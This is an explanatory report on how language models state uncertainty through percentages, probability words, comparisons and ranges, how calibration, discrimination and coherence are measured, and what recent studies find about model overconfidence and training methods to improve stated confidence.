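# How language models express uncertainty in words, comparisons and ranges

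## What it means for a model to express uncertainty

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. It sometimes gives wrong answers, and these can read as fluently as right ones. An expression of uncertainty is any part of the output that indicates how much to rely on the rest: a percentage, a word such as "probably", a remark that one answer is more likely to be right than another, or a range of values instead of a single value. In this report, "stated confidence" covers all of these.

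The earliest papers on how language models express uncertainty date from 2022, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models convey doubt. In one of those papers, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers to arithmetic problems, as a number or a word.

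### One question in four formats

Suppose a user asks a model, "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" and it answers 1869. The user has four ways to ask how sure the model is.

Asked how likely it is that the canal opened in 1869, the model might reply 80%, which implies a 20% chance that it did not. The model should also be right on about 80 of every 100 questions to which it gives that figure. The last digit may carry little information, though. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people treat multiples of five as round numbers and usually read them as approximations, whereas 52% suggests precision.

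A word such as "probably" commits the model to less than a number does. It rules out very low probabilities but leaves the rest of the range open, and its meaning varies with the speaker and the stakes. Anyone scoring the word must first convert it to a number. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) offered models seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly between 0 and 1, so that "somewhat high" counted as 0.67. They chose this spacing themselves, and a different one would have produced different scores.

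The user can also introduce a second question, such as what year the Panama Canal opened, and ask which of the two answers the model is more certain of. If the model replies "Suez", it commits only to an order and gives no number. The reply is accurate whether the model is 95% confident about Suez and 90% about Panama, or 40% and 10%. Because these comparisons express an order, a model that is surer about Suez than about Panama, and surer about Panama than about the Kiel Canal, must also be surer about Suez than about Kiel.

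Finally, the model can give a range, such as 1865 to 1873 with 90% probability. Statisticians call this a credible interval, and the remaining 10% covers all other years. A range must be at least as probable as any single year inside it, so a model that gave 1869 a probability of 80% in the first reply would contradict itself by giving this range 70%. Ranges need separate scoring rules because a very wide range is nearly always right but has little use. The model can also give a range for the probability itself ("70% to 90% sure"), which sets a lower and an upper probability for one event.

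### Where an estimate can come from

For any of these replies, several different quantities might reasonably be called "the model's uncertainty". The most direct is the token probability. A model produces text in pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could produce next, and the software selects one. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the usual way to turn these probabilities into a confidence, which is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer, each computed given the preceding text. If "18" has probability 0.95 and "69" then has 0.80, the answer "1869" gets 0.76.

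Multiplying token probabilities tends to give longer answers lower scores, regardless of their quality, because more numbers are multiplied. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean instead. For two tokens whose probabilities multiply to 0.76, the geometric mean is the square root of 0.76, or 0.87, so the same token probabilities can produce more than one figure for the same answer.

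Lin and colleagues raised the more basic objection that token probabilities measure uncertainty about how to word a claim, while a reader wants to know whether the claim is true. The answers "1869", "In 1869" and "It opened in 1869" split the probability, so each may have a low one even if the model almost never gives another year. One can add up the probabilities of the paraphrases for a short answer, but a complex claim has too many to list.

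Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by asking a second question. They had a model produce an answer, then showed it the same answer as a "proposed answer" with two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability that the model assigns to option A is called P(True). In a common variant, which *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses, the model must reply "True" or "False", and researchers divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" to exclude probability assigned to other tokens. If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" has 0.15, the result is 0.80. Paraphrase matters much less with this method, because a true claim remains true when it is reworded.

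Sampling consistency can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. Researchers ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the most frequent answer comes up. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an answer that appears in 6 of 10 samples, for a score of 0.6. Researchers have to group the answers by meaning, or "1869" and "the year 1869" would count as different answers. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe a common method in which a second model judges whether two answers imply each other. The score measures how stable the answer is, which is only a sign of accuracy, because a model that has thoroughly learned a wrong date will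 repeat it in every sample.

The remaining source is the model's stated confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* elicits it with a follow-up message, "Provide the probability that your guess is correct", and records the number the model returns. The model produces "0.8" the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in the procedure ties that number to the token probability of "1869" or to the share of samples that agree. The glossary of *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) accordingly lists a probability printed as text as "a separate observable channel".

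Ulmer and colleagues distinguish two possible uses of stated confidence. A model can report an estimate that another method has already made, or it can estimate and report in one step. In the second case, the number may be based on some internal signal of reliability. It may also reflect a learned style of talking about confidence, which Wang and Zhang regard as the main weakness of the approach.

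### When the text is all there is

Chatbot users normally don't see token probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish a model's confidence, which they compute from these probabilities, from human confidence, which is how likely a reader thinks the answer is to be right after seeing only the model's words. The calibration gap is their term for the difference in how well the two match actual accuracy. An internal signal that tracks accuracy closely doesn't help a reader if the model's prose sounds equally sure throughout.

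Programmers who reach a model through its developer's interface increasingly can't get token probabilities either. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most 5 candidate tokens at each position, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a request for the token probabilities of the frontier model Astra produced an error message. Programmers can still use sampling to measure the uncertainty of such models, but it requires several calls for each question. With a single reply, they have only the confidence the model states.

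### Calibration and discrimination

How well a set of confidences works as a guide to accuracy depends on two properties, calibration and discrimination. Confidences are calibrated if, of all the answers given at confidence p, a share p is right. They discriminate if right answers tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the actual values. We can use ten invented answers to illustrate how researchers measure each property.

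| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 points |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 40 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the answers. Here it is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.22. Real confidences take many values, so researchers first sort them into bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, which would keep the three groups above intact. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. On this small set, each of their bins would hold a single answer, whose accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so the ECE would be 0.40. The discrepancy shrinks as the set grows, but an ECE from a small sample may be misleading.

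The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The four answers at 90% contribute 3 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84, the four at 70% contribute 2 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.16, and the two at 40% contribute 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. The total is 2.32, which divided by ten gives a score of 0.232.

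Squaring the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome makes the expected score lowest, and therefore best, when the confidence equals the true chance of being right (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). A model that is right 70% of the time on some type of question has an expected score of 0.21 if it states 70%, and 0.25 if it states 90%. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules, and ECE is not one of them.

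AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the other 7 are ties, the AUROC is (16 + 3.5) / 25 = 0.78. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

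Changing the confidences and leaving the ten answers alone shows how far these measures come apart.

| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70% and 40%, as above | 0.22 | 0.232 | 0.78 |
| 75%, 50% and 0% in their place | 0 | 0.175 | 0.78 |
| 50% on every answer | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 95% on right answers, 85% on wrong ones | 0.45 | 0.363 | 1.00 |

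The second row keeps the order and corrects the numbers, so calibration becomes perfect and discrimination doesn't change. In the third row, the confidences are calibrated but don't help a reader decide which answers to trust. The last row separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it has the worst Brier score of the four because 85% confidence in a wrong answer is a large error. Which row is preferable depends on the use. The order is enough for sending the shakiest answers to a human checker, but weighing how bad a mistake would be against its probability requires accurate numbers.

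### Coherence

Calibration and discrimination both compare a model's confidence with the facts. Coherence is whether the model's confidences fit together under the laws of probability, so testing it requires no answer key. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the simplest kind of failure: for the same case, a model assigns probability 0.7 to "the claim is supported" and 0.6 to "the claim is ...". The two should sum to 1. Someone who took them as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is supported and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it is not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 30 cents either way.

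A model's answers can be calibrated without being coherent. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example. Suppose that half of 100 claims are true, and that a model assigns 100% to every true claim and 0% to every false one. Asked separately about the negation of each claim, it always assigns 50%. The first set of answers is perfect, and the second is also calibrated because half of the negations are true. But each true claim and its negation add up to 150%, and each false claim and its negation add up to 50%. Calibration does guarantee that these sums average 100%, as they do here. An average clearly different from 100% would therefore prove miscalibration, even if nobody checked which claims are true.

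Coherence doesn't guarantee calibration or discrimination either. A model that assigns 90% to every one of those claims and 10% to every negation is perfectly coherent, but its calibration is off by 40 points and it can't tell true claims from false ones. Discrimination doesn't guarantee coherence. If a model assigns 95% to every true statement and 85% to every false one, it ranks them all correctly, but its probabilities for each claim and its negation sum to 180% instead of 100%.

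### Which answer is right, and how probable each answer is

The discussion so far assumes that a confidence is the probability that an answer is right, which is easy to confuse with other quantities when the events themselves are random. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Always predicting "heads" is the best strategy and is right 70% of the time, while predicting "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time. A model that has learned to give the best answer should therefore put nearly all its token probability on "heads", and ten samples should all agree. Neither the token probability nor the agreement among samples is the probability of heads. To get 70%, the user has to ask for the probabilities and let the model state them as its answer. Wagner and Abend conclude that explicit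 reports are the sound way to get probabilities about the world from a language model, short of training a separate estimator. Their argument concerns what the stated number means, not its accuracy, which can still be very poor.

Two forecasts can state the same probability but differ in how much new evidence would change them. Suppose one coin has come up heads in half of 10,000 tosses, and another coin is bent and has never been tossed. A reasonable forecaster may say 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the forecast for the first barely moves. The probability of heads on the bent coin's next toss rises from 1/2 to 11/12, if every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start. The forecaster was unsure how either coin would land, but was also unsure of the bent coin's probability of landing heads.

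Machine-learning researchers make a related distinction, described by Ulmer and colleagues, between data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity that nothing can resolve, while model uncertainty can usually be reduced with more training data. The year the Suez Canal opened is a settled fact, so a model's doubt about it is a lack of knowledge. A single probability such as "50%" doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present. A forecaster who may answer with a range of probabilities can distinguish the two coins by giving exactly 50% for the first and perhaps 20% to 80% for the second.

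## Confidence stated as a number

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a numerical confidence from a model is to ask for it in the same reply as the answer. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Confidence Bench*. They asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explained that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip, and 25 a random guess among four options.

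Alternatively, the model answers first and the user asks for the number in a second message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked, "how confident are you that your answer is correct?" Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tried a variant called self-probing. They opened a new chat, showed the model the question and a "possible answer" with no sign that the model had written it, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

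Other prompts make the model consider alternatives. In one, the model gives several guesses with a probability for each, because psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they think about how they could be wrong. These probabilities can still add up to more than 100%. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* therefore tests a prompt for a full distribution, in which the model lists every plausible answer and gives them probabilities that add up to 100%. For open-ended questions, the list includes "None of the above" to cover answers that the model didn't list.

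The table gives that paper's results on three sets of multiple-choice questions, two of them medical, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Request | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Qwen3-4B, ECE | Qwen3-4B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with one number | 0.263 | 0.648 | 0.425 | 0.658 |
| Two guesses, a number for each | 0.178 | 0.734 | 0.393 | 0.655 |
| Full distribution | 0.136 | 0.760 | 0.202 | 0.670 |

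Accuracy varied by only about one percentage point between the prompts, so the improvement came from the confidences. Much of the gain in calibration seems to come from making the probabilities sum to 1. When the researchers dropped the instruction to do this, GPT-4.1's ECE rose to 0.223. When they then divided the probabilities by their total, it fell to 0.109, lower than with the instruction. But on open-ended questions, this division gave a lower AUROC (0.674) than having the model produce the distribution itself (0.718).

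### From round numbers to a preregistered test

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that models gave nearly all their answers a confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. They suggested that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence. GPT-4 was the best of the five models they tested, but its average AUROC was only 0.63. On a set of school mathematics problems, it stated 100% confidence in every answer and was right 93.6% of the time. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, even though its stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

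Some later models use more of the scale. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that only 30% of the confidence levels that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated on science questions were multiples of five. The share was still over 99% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

Researchers preregistered a study of 11 models, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. Developers market five of these models as reasoning models. On average, the 11 models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

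The size of this gap depends heavily on the questions. The table below gives results for the study's five conventional question sets, averaged over the 11 models.

| Question set | Task | Right | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the US law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | +17 points |
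| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Reading questions from a US college admission test | 94% | 82% | −12 points |

For HaluEval, the "right" column gives the share of supplied answers that were correct, a share the researchers set in advance. The models were overconfident on the three sets with the lowest figures in that column and underconfident on the other two.

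A test can also be hard for one model and easy for another. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B solved 38% of the logic puzzles and stated 90% confidence, while OpenAI's o3 solved 97% and stated 82%. These figures come from just 86 puzzles, because the researchers kept only those that every model answered in a usable form. They also excluded 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases like "maybe".

### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

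People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and a change in difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence.

Suppose a model gets 50% of a hard test right, 70% of a medium one and 90% of an easy one. Its average confidence on the three tests is 60%, 70% and 80%, because it only partly detects the differences in difficulty. Confidence and accuracy both average 70% across the tests, but the model is overconfident by 10 points on the hard test and underconfident by 10 points on the easy one.

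Under this explanation, a model can be overconfident without any tendency to exaggerate. A forecaster who couldn't tell the three tests apart would do best to state 70% on every question, and would then be overconfident by 20 points on the hard test. The explanation also means that a model's average overconfidence depends partly on how many hard questions the researchers chose. Michael and colleagues think overconfidence also arises because a model may lack relevant knowledge and have no indication that anything is missing.

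Differences between the question sets other than difficulty could explain some of the pattern. For example, the models gave one number per question on BoolQ but a full distribution on SciQ. Difficulty can't explain why the models were more underconfident on the reading questions than on the slightly easier science questions. But the hard-easy effect also appeared in LifeEval, a lifespan-guessing test in which the researchers varied the difficulty but not the type of question.

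### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of them newer than the ones in the preregistered study. They used 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions concern physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations, and another ask for a specific word from a well-known book. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

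They scored the models with the Brier score and compared them with a baseline that guesses at random and always states 25%. This baseline scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. However, the baseline is an odd comparison for a model that is usually right, because a perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% scores 0.21, which is worse.

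The last column of this table gives a more informative baseline, the score each model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
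| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three scores are nearly equal, but the volunteer gained the most from varying the stated confidence instead of giving the same figure every time. More of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score comes from being right often. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored just as well by stating 69% every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by stating 55% every time, because it mostly stated either about 25% or more than 80%, with little relation to whether it was right.

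The best models now tend to state less confidence than their accuracy warrants. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on all four types of question. On unknowable questions, strong models typically stated 25% confidence but picked the right option far more often than that. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to standard improved its score from 0.141 to 0.117 (lower is better). At high effort it scored 0.121, which is too close to the standard result to separate the two.

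The comparison with people is weak because it rests on one volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. How the researchers scored refusals also affects the rankings. Some OpenAI and Google models declined to quote from copyrighted books, and each refusal counted as a random answer with 25% confidence.

### Why calibration rankings can reverse

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that accuracy distorts comparisons of calibration. If a model states the same confidence q on every question and is right with frequency a, its expected calibration error (ECE) is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). Whenever q is above 50%, the Brier score improves as accuracy rises, and ECE improves too as long as the model is overconfident. For example, if two models always state 90% confidence but one is right 60% of the time and the other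 80%, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10, and their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.17.

Yang and colleagues recommend removing this effect by reweighting the more accurate model's answers so that its shares of right and wrong answers match the weaker model's. Suppose a large model is right 80% of the time and always states 95%, while a small one is right 50% of the time and always states 70%. The large model has the lower ECE, 0.15 against 0.20. Weighting each of its right answers by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each wrong answer by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 brings its accuracy down to 50%. Its ECE then rises to 0.45, and the small model ranks first.

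They also compared models using only the questions that both got right or both got wrong, and by having both rate the same pool of answers. They applied all three comparisons to pairs of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on five question sets. In about 72% of 120 cases, at least one of the three reversed the ranking by ECE. This figure overstates how often any single comparison changes the result, because a reversal in any of the three counts. For stated confidence, reweighting reversed up to 53% of ECE rankings between large and small models, depending on the setting.

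A reversal doesn't show that the original ranking was wrong. A model that always states 80% and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its results to 50% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.30. Someone who wants to know whether to believe a model's numbers in normal use needs the unadjusted score. The adjusted scores are better for testing whether a larger model has improved at judging its answers or only at answering.

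### Higher confidence in its own answers

Part of the overconfidence comes from how the conversation presents the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open-weight models the same answers to exam questions, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, the models gave figures that were 18 points higher on average for answers presented as their own. Among these models, the difference ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3-30B. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it was 11 points.

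The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's reply, including the three wrong ones, so the increase in confidence can't be justified by the model having chosen that answer over the alternatives. Flattery of the user can't explain the increase either, because it would raise confidence in the user's answers.

The simplest remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is. This lowered the ECE of the stated percentages by 0.18 on average for the six models and by 0.09 for GPT-5.2. Considerable overconfidence remained, since the average confidences in the four options still added up to well over 100%, although only one option can be right.

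The same researchers traced most of the miscalibration to instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In all six models, stated percentages had a higher ECE after this training. For Llama 3.1 70B, ECE rose from 0.17 to 0.21. It reached 0.41 when the researchers also put the prompt in the chat format, which labels the user's and the assistant's text.

### Rating invented alternatives

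Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that models are suggestible, meaning that just seeing a claim raises their confidence in it, especially when they have little information on the subject. A model might give 60% to the claim that someone was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that the same person was born in 1990.

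Their method, DINCO, uses these contradictions to correct the original number. The model generates alternative answers, called distractors, and rates each one in a separate prompt. If these ratings and the original confidence total more than 100%, DINCO divides the original confidence by the total. For example, if 1980 gets 60%, 1990 gets 60% and 1985 gets 30%, the total is 150% and the confidence in 1980 falls to 40%. A second, smaller model checks whether the alternatives contradict the answer and whether any duplicate each other. DINCO then averages the corrected confidence with sampling consistency.

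In DINCO, the model is questioned about each alternative separately, because a model given all the candidates together can make its confidence numbers add up by simple arithmetic. That would hide the suggestibility DINCO is meant to measure.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for leading models, DINCO reduced GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.547 to 0.089, while sampling consistency alone reached 0.220. DINCO's result used P(True), which requires token probabilities. Users who see only text have to rely on stated percentages instead. With those, DINCO was still better calibrated than sampling consistency (ECE of 0.161 compared with 0.220), but it was worse at picking out wrong answers (AUROC of 0.605 compared with 0.750). Both methods need about ten calls to the model per question.

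### Training a model to state better numbers

Reinforcement learning, which has a model produce many replies and strengthens those that earn a high reward, can train a model's stated confidence directly. A method called RLCR gives an answer 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but −0.01 at 10%, so the model earns more by stating low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

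However, the model can learn only from numbers that it produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%. They also proved that training pushes a model towards a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it. If 30% is the best figure for a problem, then for the same advantage in reward, training pushes a model that states 30% in one of every 1,000 replies only 1/200 as strongly as a model that states it in one of every five.

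After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still showed a strong hard-easy effect. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues' solution, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given examples, before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each problem. The target confidence for a right answer was halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and 100%, and the target for a wrong answer was halfway between that rate and 0%. With a success rate of 60%, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The targets still average 60%, since 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%.

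They then balanced the examples so that every target value appeared equally often. They kept wrong answers in the training data to teach the model low confidence, but the model didn't learn to reproduce the reasoning in those answers.

Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT improved average calibration and discrimination for all five methods tested. With RLCR, ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 0.31 to 0.18 on eight non-mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose slightly. Outside mathematics, supervised training alone nearly halved the original model's ECE but lowered its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The combined training still left a sizeable error on subjects it didn't cover.

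How a model is asked for its confidence still matters after training. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Qwen3-4B trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.32 on multiple-choice questions when it stated one number, but 0.18 when it learned to give a full distribution.

A failed experiment shows why a model needs examples of low confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state in a single reply the confidence implied by ten sampled answers. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct ones into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. His preregistered plan kept only the questions whose most frequent answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers.

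This filter removed nearly all the low targets. The model learned to state about 95% confidence whatever the question, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, close to chance. Under the preregistered rules, this result meant stopping.

Cacioli then ran an exploratory version that kept all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model, trained with the same targets shuffled among the questions, stayed at 0.501, so practising the format alone didn't cause the improvement.

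The new confidences were crude, with nearly every answer given either 5% or 95%. The model was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77% of those it rated at 95%. Its overall accuracy also fell, from 57.2% before training to 49.7% after.

The targets count correct answers, which requires an answer key, although Cacioli describes them as sampling consistency. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, but its target here is 5%. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to predict roughly which of its answers are right, not that it can report how consistent they are.

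## What probability words mean to a model

When a model writes that a treatment is "unlikely" to cause side effects, the reader will understand it correctly only if the reader and the model attach similar probabilities to the word. People often attach different probabilities to the same word, and researchers who test models compare their results with these findings on people.

### Kent's table and the pooled norms

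In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but its readers at the State Department thought it meant much lower odds. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls asking the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant. Their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

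Kent and a colleague then tried to give the words fixed meanings. They first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. Their second table started from five levels of probability.

| Phrase | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
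| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent kept "possible" out of the five levels. He wanted analysts to use it only for events whose odds they couldn't estimate, so that it would mean "neither certain nor impossible". He admitted that in ordinary speech it can also mean a fairly low probability.

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, pooled the average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between groups such as students, doctors and science writers. "Possible" was an exception, as some people put it near 0% and others near 50%.

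The average number people assign to a probability word can be far from what most of them answered. Spedden and Ryan (1992), in *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications*, asked 76 graduate students to rate a "possible human carcinogen" from 0 to 100. The mean was 43, but only three students gave a number between 31 and 49, and about a third answered 50. The average also varies between studies, from 27 to 55 across nine that Mosteller and Youtz list.

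### Why a word covers a range

Words with a single peak also cover a range, partly because people set the boundaries differently. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants. Of the 19 phrases in the resulting data set, *CAPphrase*, participants disagreed most about the meaning of "realistic possibility", even though British intelligence officials define it as a 40–50% chance.

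One person will also accept many probabilities for the same word. Psychologists describe this with a membership function, which gives each probability a score from 0 (the word doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it fits fully). Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) built these functions in *Verbal probabilities* by asking people for the lowest, best and highest probability that a phrase could mean, then joining the three points into a triangle. If someone answers 60%, 70% and 90% for "likely", the score is 1 at 70% and 0.5 at 80%. Averaging the triangles gives a curve for the whole group, and the curves of neighbouring phrases overlap.

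Official definitions of probability words help only if readers see them. Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and compared their readings with the official ranges. They measured overlap by dividing the part that the two ranges share by their total span. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone and 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets. A link to a table of definitions helped little. Readings of "unlikely" matched the official range least well.

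Context also changes the range of probabilities that people take a phrase to mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it described a frequent event than a rare one, and when it described an event with severe consequences than an equally frequent one with milder consequences. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One suggested reason is that even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche may seem high to them.

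### Eleven expressions and nineteen models

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested probability words without context. They gave 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", to 19 models, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open-weight models. They asked each model for a whole number from 0 to 100, ten times for each expression. The prompt explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant because some models had reversed the scale in early trials.

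The models' average numbers put the words in the same order as Mosteller and Youtz's human norms. Nearly all the models agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models differed most from people on "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people, and they also differed most from one another on that word.

That 14-point gap is weak evidence that models misread "possible". The human average was above 51 in some of the older studies, and 50 was the most common answer among Spedden and Ryan's students. The models' answers may mostly reflect one of the two human readings. Petridis and colleagues didn't test whether the models' answers had two peaks.

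For other words the difference is smaller but more systematic. The models gave higher numbers than people for both negative words ("unlikely", "improbable") and positive ones ("likely", "probable"), and both differences were statistically clear. The evidence that the bias is larger for negative words is thin, although in the abstract the researchers describe the divergence as "at the negative end". The bias for negative words was larger by a mean of 2.1 points and a median of 0.9. Two significance tests gave p-values of 0.05 and 0.067, and the difference wasn't significant in a second version of the experiment. In the body of the paper, the researchers call the larger bias for negative words suggestive.

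In that second version, the models also had to give a reason of three or four sentences. Most models' answers then varied less from one attempt to the next, but answers differed more between models, and the numbers stayed higher than the human ones. The requested format listed the number before the reason, so a model that filled it in order wrote its number before explaining it.

Explaining also led to new mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes rated "impossible" at 50% for lack of context, and once reversed the scale and rated it at 90%. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b rated "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often anyone would type the text of the prompt. Several leading models gave more varied answers for "possible", perhaps because each model settled on different readings in different attempts.

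### Opposites that fall short of 100

Petridis and colleagues also added the average numbers for pairs of opposites.

| Pair | Sum for models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
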